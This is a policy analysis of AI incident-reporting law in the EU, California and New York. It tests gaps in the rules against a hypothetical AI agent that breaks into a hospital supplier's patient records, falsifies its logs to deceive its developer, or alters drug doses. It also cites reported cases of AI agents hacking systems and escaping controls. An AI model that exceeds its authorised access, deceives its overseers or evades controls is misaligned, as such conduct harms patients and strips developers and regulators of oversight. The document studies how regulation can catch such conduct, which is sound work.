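Suppose a hospital group has clinics in Paris, Los Angeles and New York. One of its suppliers uses an AI agent to chase unpaid invoices. The agent guesses a password and reads 40,000 patients' files, but it changes nothing and nobody is injured. The agent runs on a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which a large developer sells in all three places. The developer has signed the EU's Code and discovers the intrusion on 1 February 2027.

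Under the Code, the developer should tell the AI Office by 6 February if this is a serious cybersecurity breach. It seems to be one, given the number of files. The Commission's wording could refer only to attacks on a model, but the Institute for Law & AI argues that it also covers attacks by a model. Reading the files may also have breached EU data protection rules, which protect a fundamental right. The Code allows 15 days, until 16 February, to report that. A developer that had not signed the Code could dispute whether the Act's own definition covers the case.

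In California, the developer has no duty to report, because nobody died or was injured and the damage is far from catastrophic. A duty could arise if the agent had falsified its logs to deceive the developer, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer would then have to report to the Office of Emergency Services by 16 February. New York uses the same definition, so the developer has no duty to report there either. If the agent had falsified its logs in that way, the New York deadline would be 4 February.

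A more dangerous version could also go unreported in both states, for example if the agent altered some drug doses and a nurse noticed before any patient took them. California's 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, which usually means someone has been hurt.

The hospital group would have its own reporting duties. EU data protection law normally gives it 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, and American health privacy law gives it up to 60 days to notify patients and the federal health department. But neither agency supervises AI developers, and the hospital group may not know that the intruder was an AI agent.

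Real cases have had similar results. California concluded that the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about that break-in but not about the RubyGems incident. The Institute for Law & AI writes that the company has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

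### Small, averted and permanent harms

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) developed eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response and tried them on ten cases. Under the criteria, five cases warranted escalation, two an alert and three no action. They also compared the criteria with the EU AI Act and SB 53. Schwab and colleagues identify three gaps based on this work.

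Neither law requires companies to add up related small incidents. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 nonconsensual images an hour, and the harm was severe only in total. If an AI agent stole $300,000 from each of 4,000 small firms, the total would be $1.2 billion, but SB 53 counts damage from "a single incident", so the developer could argue that none of the thefts reached the $1 billion threshold. EU rules already require banks to combine computer failures that have the same cause.

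Companies also have no general duty to report near misses, although a near miss can expose the same weakness as a real disaster. Aviation investigators study near misses without assigning blame. International health rules require a country to report even a single case of smallpox, without waiting to see whether it spreads. Gomez and colleagues found that SB 53 contains one comparable reporting rule, which covers models that deceive their developers.

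The third gap concerns permanent harm. The hospital group could change its passwords within an hour, but it could never recall patients' files that an agent had posted online. Neither law requires a company to report an incident just because the harm is permanent. The EU Act covers disruption of infrastructure only if it is "irreversible" as well as serious, so a company need not report serious but repairable disruption under that heading.

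Emotional dependence on chatbots fits incident rules badly for another reason: it has no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring its rate, as banks monitor fraud losses, and raising the alarm when it rises abnormally.

Ten selected cases can show how a rule fails but not how often it does. The researchers' own criteria also called for no action on an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, so better criteria would still miss some cases.

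The Institute for Law & AI recommends that California require developers to report events they can observe, such as a model getting around its controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself, even if no one is harmed. The hospital case would then probably be reportable. Officials would have more reports to sort, but developers would no longer have to guess whether an event had increased the risk of catastrophe. The institute also recommends that the state be able to demand records and testimony, and that companies be required to preserve evidence for five years. Vague terms can stall a reporting law for years. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure in 2022 and still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

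### Open-weight models

A developer that runs its own model can see how people use it, block accounts and search old conversations after an incident. If it publishes the model's parameters, it can do none of this for copies on other people's computers, and users can remove the safeguards. The developer may never hear of an incident, in which case California's 15-day deadline for reporting it never starts.

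Open weights also have large benefits, some of which help with supervision. Researchers can examine the model without the company's permission and repeat one another's tests. A hospital can run the model on its own computers, so patients' records never leave the building. A small firm can adapt the model to a local language and keep using it even if the developer raises its prices or closes.

After a model is published, regulators can still supervise companies that host it or build products on it, but not someone who runs a copy at home. Regulators therefore have to do most of their work before publication. Evaluators should test the model with its safeguards removed, because a criminal could use that version.

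### Models below the threshold and inside the company

SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with models below its compute threshold but does not require them to. The legislature acknowledged in the law that such models may become dangerous and need further legislation. OpenAI has not made public whether the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was above the threshold. The Institute for Law & AI proposes requiring frontier developers to report incidents with any of their general-purpose models. OpenAI would then have to report such an incident either way, but a company whose models have all stayed below the threshold still would not.

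Companies may also use a powerful model internally for months before they sell it, or never sell it. SB 53 requires no transparency report for such a model, because that duty begins when outsiders get access. Large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but the law does not specify how thorough the underlying assessments must be, so a company that looks less carefully will have less to report. In the EU, the AI Office's power over purely internal models is in dispute. Even if it has that power, the 36 people who oversee the most advanced models would struggle to monitor laboratories in California.

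Internal use matters especially for recursive self-improvement, because a company would probably have its own researchers use a model capable of it before anyone else. The recommendations that California Governor Gavin Newsom published in November would require independent testing throughout training and development. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. They are not yet law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and the next governor will decide whether to adopt them.
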